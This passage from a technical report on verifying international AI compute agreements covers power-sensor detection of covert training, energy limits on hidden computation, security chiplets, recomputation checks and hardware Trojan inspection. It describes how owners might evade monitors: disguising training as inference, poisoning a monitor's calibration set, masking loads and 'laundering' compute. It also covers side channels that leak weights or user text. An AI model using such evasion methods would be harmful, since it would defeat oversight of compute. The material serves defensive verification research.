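The best evidence so far comes from probes on power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current-sensing coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples per second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models it had not learned from.

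Training can be told apart from inference because each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which inference lacks. The accelerator mostly waits for memory during this update, so its power briefly drops. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and reducing the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second lowered accuracy only to 95%. Either of the on-chip sensors described above could easily sample at that rate.

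Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested each against detection software that had learned from the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth trains only a small set of added weights and hides the short updates among long stretches of inference. The software caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught a similar disguise only 43% of the time, and it used readings from the accelerator itself, which an owner's software could falsify.

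These methods need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs recordings only of the work an owner has declared, and flags anything that looks different. In a test on 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200 running a small language model, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

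That is a useful start, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that no false-alarm rates had been published for detecting training from power. But the accelerator was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. If 100,000 accelerators each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 per hour. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during harmless non-AI work that Kimpson had left out of the declaration.

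The owner could also corrupt the recordings of declared work. Kimpson split these into one set that taught the monitor what declared work looks like and another that set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 in the second set made the monitor miss one hidden training run completely, without causing extra false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test each monitor with disguised training.

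Large training runs are easier to recognise in one respect, because thousands of accelerators work in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that power peaks during training coincide so closely that a data centre has only about 3% of its power capacity to spare, compared with 21% during inference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this shared rhythm in simulated data-centre power. With a meter that took two readings per second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises tested, only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day.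 In small experiments, reaching the same result with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing. Security dies could look for the same rhythm by sharing a few readings per second, which would require very little bandwidth.

### From energy to operations

Recognising training does not reveal how much computing it used. Energy can provide an upper limit:

maximum operations = (*E* − *E*₀) / *e*

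*E* is the measured energy, *E*₀ is the least energy the accelerator would use while idle for the same time, and *e* is the least energy it needs for one more operation.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle power of at least 60 watts on Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. The most energy-efficient operations used about 0.76 picojoules each with 16-bit numbers and 0.51 picojoules with 8-bit numbers. If an A100 uses an average of 200 watts for a day, subtracting 60 watts of idle power leaves 140 watts, or 12.1 million joules over the day. That is enough for 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations at 16 bits or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits.

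These limits are very cautious because they assume that the accelerator is multiplying zeros, which is useless work that takes little energy because few transistors switch. When the team ran part of a real language model using 8-bit matrix multiplication, each operation took at least 2.53 pJ, which would reduce the 8-bit limit to 4.8 × 10¹⁸. At the A100's full 400 watts, the 16-bit limit would exceed the number of operations the chip could perform in a day at its top speed, so the energy measurement would add nothing.

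A newer accelerator would need its own measurements, but its ratings give a rough estimate of its energy per operation. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, and it uses up to 1,200 watts. That is 0.48 pJ per 16-bit operation and 0.24 pJ per 8-bit operation. If 10,000 B200s averaged 600 watts above idle for 30 days, that energy would be enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits or 6.5 × 10²⁵ at 8 bits. Under an agreement with a limit of 5 × 10²⁵, a verifier could therefore rule out a violation at 16 bits but not at 8 bits. The least energy per operation is probably below these averages, so a cautious verifier would have to assume even more operations.

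### How much work could an owner hide?

An owner who wanted to cheat would probably declare some legitimate work and hide other work behind it. On the A100, a declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, mainly depending on the numbers involved. The verifier has to allow for the expensive case. The owner can choose cheap data and spend the difference on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 pJ − 1.10 pJ) × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy] / 0.51 pJ

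Each declared operation could therefore hide about two others. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues found that the worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the accelerator's capacity. The owner could then hide 1.16 times as many operations as the accelerator could perform at 16 bits in the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses faster 8-bit arithmetic.

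This is a theoretical maximum, and the owner might not achieve all the savings at once. In a real test, the team hid 41% of an accelerator's capacity while using no more energy than honest work could have used.

The limit falls if the verifier has other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one approach, in which inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on trusted hardware and use power readings to check that the declared work accounts for the total. The table shows how the limit changes as Kimpson and colleagues add evidence and assumptions. Each row includes those from the rows above it.

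| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of rerunning the declared work at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much per operation as the real model tested | 0.071 |
| The accelerator was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The second row depends on the clock speed because accelerators usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work lowers the limit only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no verifier can currently establish the clock speed reliably, but suggest an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

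A security die would be millimetres from the compute die and, if the two shared a power supply, could measure the supply voltage directly. This could be the biggest advantage of sensing power from inside the package.

Even the lowest limit would still allow a serious violation. If it applied to each of 100,000 accelerators, an owner could hide the work of 5,900 of them, almost three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Kimpson and colleagues have not calculated the limit for a whole data centre, where the owner could also choose how to divide the declared work among accelerators.

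### Sources of error

The A100's idle power ranged from 63 watts before it had loaded any program to as much as 96 watts just after heavy work. Fetching data from DRAM also takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, so a program that mostly moves data performs few operations for the energy it uses. The upper limit on operations would still hold, but it could be far above the true number. A sensor that measured only the compute die's power supply would exclude much of the memory's power and give a tighter limit.

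Calibration is another difficulty. Energy use agreed to within 2–3% across four A100s, but activity patterns were less stable. When Kimpson used a few minutes of recordings from one day as the reference, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the original session. Recording over several days helped. Sensors on a security die would also drift as their transistors aged. If the security die controlled the compute die's reset signal, it could briefly hold the compute die in reset and take a new baseline.

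An owner might add dummy calculations to mask forbidden work. These use extra energy, so they can't make the estimated upper limit on operations too low, but they could hide the regular power pattern of training. The owner could also add a load to the circuit board that draws more current whenever the accelerator draws less. This might hide the accelerator's changes in current from a meter on the board's supply, but it shouldn't hide them from a sensor that measures only the current entering the compute die. A droop sensor would be more vulnerable, because the owner controls the board's voltage regulators and could add false signals to the supply.

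However accurate the sensors were, a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models as training algorithms improved. If a new method needed half as many operations to produce an equally capable model, the energy readings could also fall by half. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such improvements among the main threats to limits on computing. The parties would have to lower the limit as methods improved.

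### Keeping the owner's secrets

A sensor that can recognise training can also collect trade secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which an observer worked out a model's structure from a GPU's magnetic emissions, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered weights as well.

Power measurements could also reveal users' conversations. Many language models have separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, an outline of Kulp's research for a training programme in AI safety, describes how an observer might use power fluctuations or radio signals to find out which experts a model used, and then guess the tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the experts a model used.

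Sensors on the compute die might also detect the security die's power use while it signs a report, which could help the owner recover the security die's private key. Petrie and Aarne say that a guarantee processor must do its cryptography without revealing information through timing or power. Giving the security die its own voltage regulator would help, but it would also make the compute die's activity harder to sense. The security die might therefore need one power supply for the circuits that use its keys and another for its sensors.

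The best protection for the owner would be to keep the raw readings inside the package. The security die could analyse them itself and send out only an hourly energy total, or a signed statement that the accelerator had followed the rules. The maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies it can carry and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* starts from this formula and estimates that affordable equipment could limit leaks from a server rack to around kilobits per second. A security die could report far less than that. Kimpson's equipment recorded about 3.2 megabits per second, while a 32-bit total once an hour comes to less than a hundredth of a bit per second.

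Such brief reports would make alarms harder to investigate. As with memory snapshots, the owner could store the full readings while the security die kept only their hashes. In a dispute, the owner could then show inspectors the few minutes of readings that were relevant.

The owner might also insist on a slower sensor, so that even a dishonest security die could collect little data. If a model produced 50 tokens per second, a sensor taking 38,000 samples per second would collect 760 samples per token. At two samples per second, it would collect one for every 25 tokens. In the data-centre simulation, two samples per second was enough to detect most large training runs, though a sensor that slow would probably miss the brief drops in power that expose disguised training on a single accelerator.

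## What must the security die still take on trust from the compute die?

The security die measures power with its own sensors, so a dishonest compute die can't simply invent the readings. Much of the other evidence is less reliable. The security die could measure some things itself and check others by repeating part of the accelerator's work, but it would have to trust the compute die for anything that only the compute die's own circuits can report.

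| Evidence | How the security die would get it | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | The compute die reports them | The counters include every operation |
| Firmware hash | The compute die reports it | This firmware is running, and keeps running |
| Results of calculations | Checks a sample by recomputation | The compute die did no other work |
| Memory contents | Measures them, if it is on the memory path | The compute die keeps no important data elsewhere |
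| Link traffic | Measures it on links that pass through the security die | There are no other links |
| Obedience to a stop signal | Measures whether power and traffic fall | The compute die will obey next time |

The security die must trust the compute die to report which firmware it is running. The firmware hash comes from the compute die's root of trust, which a dishonest designer could build to always report the approved hash. If the security die delivered the firmware itself, it could confirm what it sent but not what the compute die then ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests ways to show that approved firmware stays in place, such as a counter that advances whenever the chip runs anything else, or challenges at random times that the firmware must answer quickly. These would help against an owner who tampers with the firmware, but would do little against the chip's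 designer, because the counter and the circuits that answer the challenges are part of the compute die.

### The limited view of a security chiplet

In their June 2026 survey, Williams and colleagues argue that making the root of trust a chiplet is not enough. The chiplet can observe only what the package's internal network delivers to it, so a malicious chiplet elsewhere in the package can misbehave undetected. A Trojan in the network could also bypass the root of trust's defences, and the root-of-trust chiplet might itself contain a Trojan if an untrusted factory made it.

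The argument is strongest against a security die at the edge of the package. Suppose two compute dies exchange data over a direct link, and the security die has only a management link to one of them. The compute dies could train a forbidden model together and still report that they were idle, using valid keys and signatures.

Williams and colleagues' remedy is the active interposer, whose monitors no message between chiplets could avoid.

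But this makes the interposer the component that everyone has to trust. Nabeel and colleagues intended their 2020 design partly for government agencies that buy chiplets on the open market and build small numbers of systems for themselves. Such an agency only needs an interposer that it trusts, but rival states need one that they both trust, and a factory that reassures one state would probably worry the other.

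An accelerator's interposer often comes from the same foundry as its compute dies. Vashistha and colleagues warn that interposers can also contain Trojans. A passive interposer leaves less room for hidden circuits, but a dishonest supplier could still add a wire between two dies or route traffic around the security die. Encryption would protect the security die's own messages but not reveal the extra wire.

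Even a trusted active interposer would not detect work done inside a single chiplet, which Nabeel and colleagues left out of their threat model. That work is what the verifier of an AI agreement cares about. In stacked designs such as the MI455X, much of the traffic between dies also stays above the interposer. Nor does the remedy suit an accelerator whose interposer comes from an untrusted supplier. The remedy would work better if rival states built the interposer jointly, but they would then have a much larger piece of silicon to audit.

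### Would monitoring memory be enough?

Petrie aims for guarantees that don't depend on trusting the compute die, which seems realistic for some claims. A chiplet under the HBM would record the memory's contents directly, including a large model's weights, and the compute die could not alter the record afterwards.

The compute die could still make the record hard to interpret by encrypting data before storing it. The security die would record the amount of data and where it went, but it could not determine whether the data was a model's weights. The agreement could require the owner to account for every block of data as either a declared input or the result of a declared calculation. Encrypted data that was neither would count as a violation.

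In the same study, Baker and colleagues also suggest testing a cluster by filling its memory with known data and checking that it can return the data. If an MI455X held 432 gigabytes of random data, its memory would have no room for a hidden model, since random data can't be compressed. The compute die would have to keep the hidden model in on-die memory or send it away over an undeclared link.

Most accelerators have little on-die memory, but the Corsair accelerator, which d-Matrix (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference, has 2 gigabytes that transfer data at 150 TB/s. Its 256 gigabytes of external memory transfer only 0.4 TB/s. A model with 3 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so Corsair could load it once and then run it with very little external memory traffic. A monitor on the external memory would miss most of this work, though a power sensor would detect that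 the chip was busy.

Larger models would have to be spread across many chips. A thousand Corsairs together have 2 terabytes of on-die memory, enough for a trillion 16-bit weights, although training would need several times more. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, so a monitor on their external links could detect work that a memory monitor missed.

Monitoring memory would therefore free the verifier from relying on the compute die's reports about large models in memory, but the verifier would still need to know that the die had no large hidden memory and no hidden links. Inspectors might be able to establish these hardware facts once for each design and then confirm them on samples.

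### Recomputing a sample

The security die could check that an accelerator did its declared work by repeating a random sample of the calculations. The compute die would have to commit to its results before the security die revealed which calculations were in the sample. Otherwise, the compute die could do only those calculations as declared.

The chance of detection follows the same formula as the random checks at the data centre's boundary. If a fraction *p* of the results is false, each check misses them with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent checks find at least one is

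*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 99% chance when *p* is small, *n* must be about 4.6/*p*.

A security die of the size Petrie and Aarne want would have 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, or about 13 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it checked single entries of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, it would need 26 TB/s of data to run at full speed, more than all the MI455X's memory can deliver.

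Checking blocks of 128 × 128 entries reduces the required bandwidth to about 0.2 TB/s, because the security die can use each row and column 128 times. Each block takes 268 million operations to check, so the security die could check about 48,500 of the 9.3 million blocks the accelerator would produce each second.

| Share of blocks that are false | Checks for a 99% chance of detection | Time needed |
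|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 0.9 milliseconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 95 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 26 hours |

An owner who skipped a tenth of the declared work to make time for a hidden training run would almost certainly be caught within a few milliseconds. The checks would also help the owner, since they could expose a Trojan that sabotaged training by introducing errors.

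The security die could use a mathematical shortcut to check every multiplication instead of a sample. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) mentions checking random combinations of a matrix's rows and columns. To test whether *C* = *AB*, the security die picks a random list of zeros and ones, *x*, and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For matrices of this size, the test takes about 2,700 times fewer operations than the original multiplication. With exact arithmetic, each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false result, so seven tests would have a more than 99% chance. Running seven tests on every multiplication would use about half of the security die's computing power, but the die would have to read all the matrices, at around 0.9 TB/s.

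Both methods need access to the inputs and outputs. Accelerators often combine several steps and keep the intermediate results on the compute die, so the security die would have to repeat the whole sequence. It would also have to copy the inputs before the accelerator overwrote them. Petrie and Aarne warn that internal state the security die can't access would make the checks difficult.

Correct results don't prove that the accelerator did all the work the owner claims. An owner could declare a thousand identical requests to a language model, calculate the answer once and copy it 999 times, which would free the accelerator for other work. Every recomputation would still match the declared result. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must also rule out declared work that takes less computation to fake than to carry out, but it is unclear which tests would be enough.

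Recomputation also can't detect undeclared work, so the security die would still need power or traffic measurements. Interpreting them would require knowing the accelerator's true capacity, and Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might misstate it. They suggest comparing a new chip with known ones, or scanning its circuits to work out how much it can do per clock cycle.

### When honest chips disagree

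Two chips can run the same calculation correctly and get different answers, because they round after many of the steps and may add the numbers in a different order. In a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 if the chip works from left to right. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504 and the final answer is 0.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four multiplications whose results should add up to 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0. A security die that required exact agreement could therefore wrongly flag an honest owner. If it accepted small differences, a dishonest owner could disguise harmful changes as rounding errors.

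The security die could avoid this problem by copying the accelerator's rounding exactly. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips to work out the order and precision of the chips' internal additions. They then reproduced 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Because they worked this out by testing the chips from outside, the designers of a security die might not need Nvidia's trade secrets.

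*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) extended this to the main parts of a small language model. Cankaya's software matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one part of the model. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. To repeat a calculation exactly, a verifier needs to know the chip type, model weights, software versions, how the owner divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chip processed together.

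These rounding differences may reveal undeclared requests, because processing extra requests alongside the declared ones often changes the order in which the chip does its additions. They would not show what the extra requests contained. In Cankaya's tests, the number of requests stopped affecting how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so this method would miss some hidden work.

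Training is harder to reproduce because some training software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, and that order can change between runs. Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer versions with a fixed order, and an agreement could require them.

Exact copying would also make the checks slower. Cankaya estimates that imitating the order of additions in software would take at least ten times as much computing. At a tenth of its speed, the security die in the example would still need only about one second to detect one false block in a thousand. Dedicated circuits would be faster but might need a redesign for each new accelerator. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a commercial service, which requires all operators and verifiers to use the same chip architecture. A security die following this rule might have to use the accelerator company's arithmetic circuits,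 which would make the die harder to audit.

### Undeclared links and false counts

An undeclared link could let accelerators work together without the verifier's knowledge. The link might be an extra wire, a radio, or a signal hidden inside a declared connection. Cankaya and colleagues note that an optical fibre that normally carries data in the light's brightness could carry more in its polarisation. A security die would remove this hidden signal if it received the data and sent it on as a new signal, but not if it only received a copy.

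The owner might also mix monitored accelerators with modified ones that don't record what they exchange. Baker and colleagues suggest that each monitored chip could work only with chips that have a valid certificate. This would not prevent communication over a link hidden from the security die. A memory monitor might detect the data once it arrived, because no declared input or calculation would explain it. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware and its surroundings to rule out the link itself.

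Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations in a training run shows how much damage a false report could do. Each accelerator's interlock keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each. It sends this list with all outgoing data, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher count for each accelerator, which prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each added the other's total to its own, the first would end up with 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

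The method depends on each local count being correct. If every compute die's counters left out a fifth of its operations, the total would be a fifth too low, even if every interlock signed its count without altering it. Power sensors would provide an independent upper limit, and memory traffic could reveal implausibly low counts, but neither would give the exact number.

An owner could also evade the count by hiding the results of an earlier training run in what looks like ordinary data from outside the cluster, since the new run would start with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data, or that the hardware could accept it only after a long delay. If each run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and the next run could use its results only after three months, an owner would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations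 in stages. But an undeclared link would bypass both the delay and the count.

### Hidden triggers and ignored locks

Testing a compute die might not reveal a Trojan. Mark Tehranipoor, a hardware security professor at the University of Florida, warns in *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) that most Trojans will respond only to specific triggers. The die could pass every test and start misbehaving when it received a secret sequence of data. Continuously recomputing a random sample of results would catch a Trojan that falsified many of them. If the Trojan leaked data but left the results correct, only a monitor on the link it used could detect it.

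The same problem affects locks that keep a chiplet inactive until a security module has authenticated it, as Tehranipoor proposes. In an accelerator, the compute die's designer would have to build this lock and could add a secret way to open it.

The security die could test the lock by sending stop signals at random times. Memory traffic should cease almost immediately, and power should fall to its idle level. This would expose a lock that never worked, but a compute die with a hidden trigger could stop in thousands of tests and then keep running after a real stop signal. The security die's power sensors would detect this, which might be enough to deter a covert violator but wouldn't deter an overt one.

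To stop an overt violator, the security die would have to control something that the compute die needs and can't supply for itself. If all memory traffic passed through the security die, the security die could stop returning data, leaving the compute die with only its on-die memory. A switch on the compute die's power supply would require far less bandwidth and would also stop models small enough to run in on-die memory. Either method would work without the compute die's cooperation, unless the owner found a way to connect the memory or power directly.

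## Is a small separate die easier to audit?

All of these checks depend on the security die being trustworthy. This is much easier to confirm when the die is small, but published experiments have tested only parts of the process.

### From source code to silicon

Engineers write a digital chip as source code that describes what its circuits do in each clock cycle. Synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and their connections. The gates come from the foundry's library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits for functions such as AND or NOT. Other software arranges the cells and wires into a layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip. A mask maker copies the layout onto masks, and the foundry uses the masks to print each layer onto wafers.

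| Step | What auditors could do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read it and run tests | A backdoor that looks like a mistake or has a rare trigger |
| Formal verification | Prove that the code has certain properties | Properties nobody thought to specify |
| Synthesis | Use independent software to check that the netlist matches the code | A flaw that both programs share |
| Layout | Extract a netlist from the layout and compare the two | Changes inside closed blocks |
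| Masks | Compare them with the layout | A swap after the inspection |
| Fabrication | Watch the production line | Subtle chemical changes to transistors |
| Finished dies | Examine samples under a microscope | Altered dies outside the sample |

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a secret trigger in a security die, just as in a compute die. If the trigger were a 64-bit number, trying every number at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. Formal verification can cover every number at once by proving mathematically that no input causes a forbidden event, such as a key leaving the die. But the proof applies to the source code, and a physical die can still leak a key through its power use.

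### Open designs with closed parts

The closest existing model for a security die is OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust available as a separate chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chipmaker Nuvoton makes it, and Chromebooks with the chip are already on sale. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, which exercise over 90% of the design. In March, Google expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation.

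*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacks on the real chips. The researchers looked for keys in the chip's physical emissions and used lasers to disrupt its circuits, which can make a processor skip a security check even if the source code is correct. They found vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip. The test tools are also open source, so a suspicious government could repeat the experiments.

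Caliptra is a less direct model, a block for other companies to build into processors, accelerators and storage drives (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Its specification, source code and firmware are public, but the rest of the chip stays closed to auditors. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 in October 2025, and its summary of the programme for an industry conference a year later lists talks on attestation for whole packages. A treaty could put the same code on a separate die, though states other than the US would probably want their own version, since four American companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) settle major technical questions about Caliptra by a three-quarters vote.

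A chip made from open source code still contains closed parts. Suppliers usually provide memory blocks as finished layouts under confidentiality agreements. Analogue circuits, such as clock generators and voltage sensors, are often proprietary too. OpenTitan's public code contains only a simplified model of its analogue circuits. These include the random-number generator's noise source, which an auditor worried about predictable keys would want to examine first.

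Foundries also keep their cell libraries confidential. A treaty could require the security die's designers to share the layout with both states, but the foundry would have to agree. The parties could avoid this problem by choosing one of the few processes with a public library. The best-known ones are at 130 nanometres (nm) or older, which would make the die slow.

### Comparing real chips with their layouts

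*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in 2023, reports the best public test of the final step. They had four chips made with progressively finer processes. Nobody could add Trojans to the finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead (Innovations Report, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). This made each chip appear to have four extra logic cells and six replaced ones, at random positions. A second team had to find these 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

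The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and used a scanning electron microscope to photograph the lowest layer, which contains the cells. It then used software to check for logic where the design had only filler, and to compare each cell with others of the same type.

| Process | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
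| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The 517 false alarms are few enough to check by hand. Dirt caused some of them, and on the 28 nm chip a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The perfect results on the three older processes are encouraging, but they cover only 30 changes, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

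Random changes are also easier to find than changes by an expert. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of each cell's vias, the tiny metal contacts that connect it to the wiring above. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study missed at 28 nm, and reduced false alarms at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

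However, some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 40 and 90 nm, and none at 65 nm. One pair consists of an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on without inverting it. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a Trojan for Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Replacing two cells in the 28 nm version gave every program full privileges. The team never manufactured the altered design, and normal use would probably expose such a crude backdoor. A backdoor with a secret trigger would need more changes.

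Leaving out the nine cell types in those pairs solves the problem, and it increased the area of the 28 nm design by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert cells of these types, but they would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. The designers of a security die could easily adopt this rule.

Both studies assume that the agreed layout is honest. They also examine only the lowest layer, so they could miss a change to the wiring above. Checking the wiring means removing and photographing one layer at a time. This usually uses up several chips because mistakes can't be undone. A foundry could also alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing their shape. Dorschel and colleagues say that special microscope methods can reveal such changes, but that covering a whole die would be expensive.

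### How far behind are the inspectors?

Public inspection methods are many years behind the newest chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuits from the finished product. Most of the studies that named a process used chips between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered finer processes, and none covered the type of transistor in the latest 2 nm chips. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven papers. Governments may have better secret methods, but these would not reassure a rival government.

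Better software has not closed the gap. Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *DEEP-LENS*, used machine learning to detect layout changes with over 91% accuracy. They trained and tested the model on images of about 0.2% of a small processor whose cells were 700 to 800 nm wide, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on finer chips.

X-rays might eventually let inspectors check a die without destroying it. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm, but the method needs a synchrotron, a large research facility that produces intense X-rays. The laboratory equipment in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) took just over 10 hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip. Its developers think two hours would have been enough. Even at that speed, imaging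 a die of 4 square millimetres with circuits 10 micrometres deep would take more than seven years.

### Why a small die helps

At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, photographing the lowest layer of a 4-square-millimetre security die would take about 150 hours. An 800-square-millimetre compute die would take 3.4 years, and the images would be far too coarse to show 2 nm circuits.

Small dies are also cheap enough to destroy for inspection. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, told the trade fair COMPAMED that the method can't guarantee that any surviving chip is clean, but that inspecting a few random samples can show that Trojans in a production batch are very unlikely. If a foundry altered 5% of the dies, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered die. Ten microscopes could photograph the cells of all 59 in about five weeks.

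An attacker might alter far fewer dies. A mask has room for around 200 copies of a die this small, and a dishonest mask maker could change just one of them. If the parties made five million security dies, 25,000 would then contain the Trojan, more than enough for a large hidden training run. Inspectors could compare all the copies on the mask with one another, or destructively inspect at least one die from each mask position.

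The production run would be short enough to guard closely. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 15,000 of these dies, so five million would need about 330 wafers, plus extras to cover samples and defects.

### Avoiding trust in one foundry

Inspectors might still worry that the foundry had hidden something they could not find. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and comparing their answers. But they warn that one compromised processor could then sabotage the accelerator. Whether it could depends on the voting rule used when the processors disagree.

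| Arrangement | Could one hostile die stop permitted work? | Could one hostile die allow forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|
| One die | Yes | Yes |
| Two dies, both must approve | Yes | No |
| Two dies, either can approve | No | Yes |
| Three dies, two must approve | No | No |

Three dies therefore look best, but two rival states would need a third manufacturer that neither could secretly control, and a trustworthy way to count the dies' votes. If the compute die counted them, its designer could make it ignore the result. Switches on the compute die's power supply could count them instead. Current would reach the compute die through three parallel paths, each with two switches in series controlled by a different pair of dies, so it would flow only if at least two dies approved.

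A hostile die might also ignore the vote and short-circuit the package's power supply, or activate UCIe's emergency shutdown wire. Each die would need its own current limiter, and the security dies should have no connection to the shutdown wire. Voting also doesn't protect secrecy, because any die that receives the owner's data might leak it. And since each foundry has its own cell library, auditors would have three layouts to check.

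A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) offers a different kind of protection because the user configures the chip's circuits after purchase, so the foundry can't know in advance which ones will handle a key. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The parties could also load different configurations that do the same job, which would defeat many Trojans that rely on a circuit being in a particular place.

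But an FPGA also has permanent circuits, including the ones that load its configuration, and a Trojan there could survive any change of configuration. Manufacturers keep their configuration file formats secret. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers had only partly decoded these formats and had often broken the encryption that protects the files. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the owner could substitute another one at every start-up. The parties could commission a small programmable die with a public file format, but it would be slower and several times larger than a fixed design with the same functions.

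Rival states could instead supervise one production line together. The line would need to satisfy both sides, whereas trusted foundries serve a single government's defence agencies. Each state could check the masks, guard the wafers and choose its own samples. The foundry's engineers would understand the process far better than visiting inspectors, and the host state could expel the inspectors during a dispute. Joint production still seems the most practical of the three approaches for a first security die, because the run is short and each accelerator needs only one extra die. Voting would make more sense if the parties could find a third manufacturer they both accepted.

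### Could an older process handle the traffic?

A die made on an older process is easier to inspect, but its circuits are larger and slower. This hardly matters for handling identities, licences and power readings. OpenTitan-like circuits on a 65 nm die could easily handle UCIe's 800-megabit management link.

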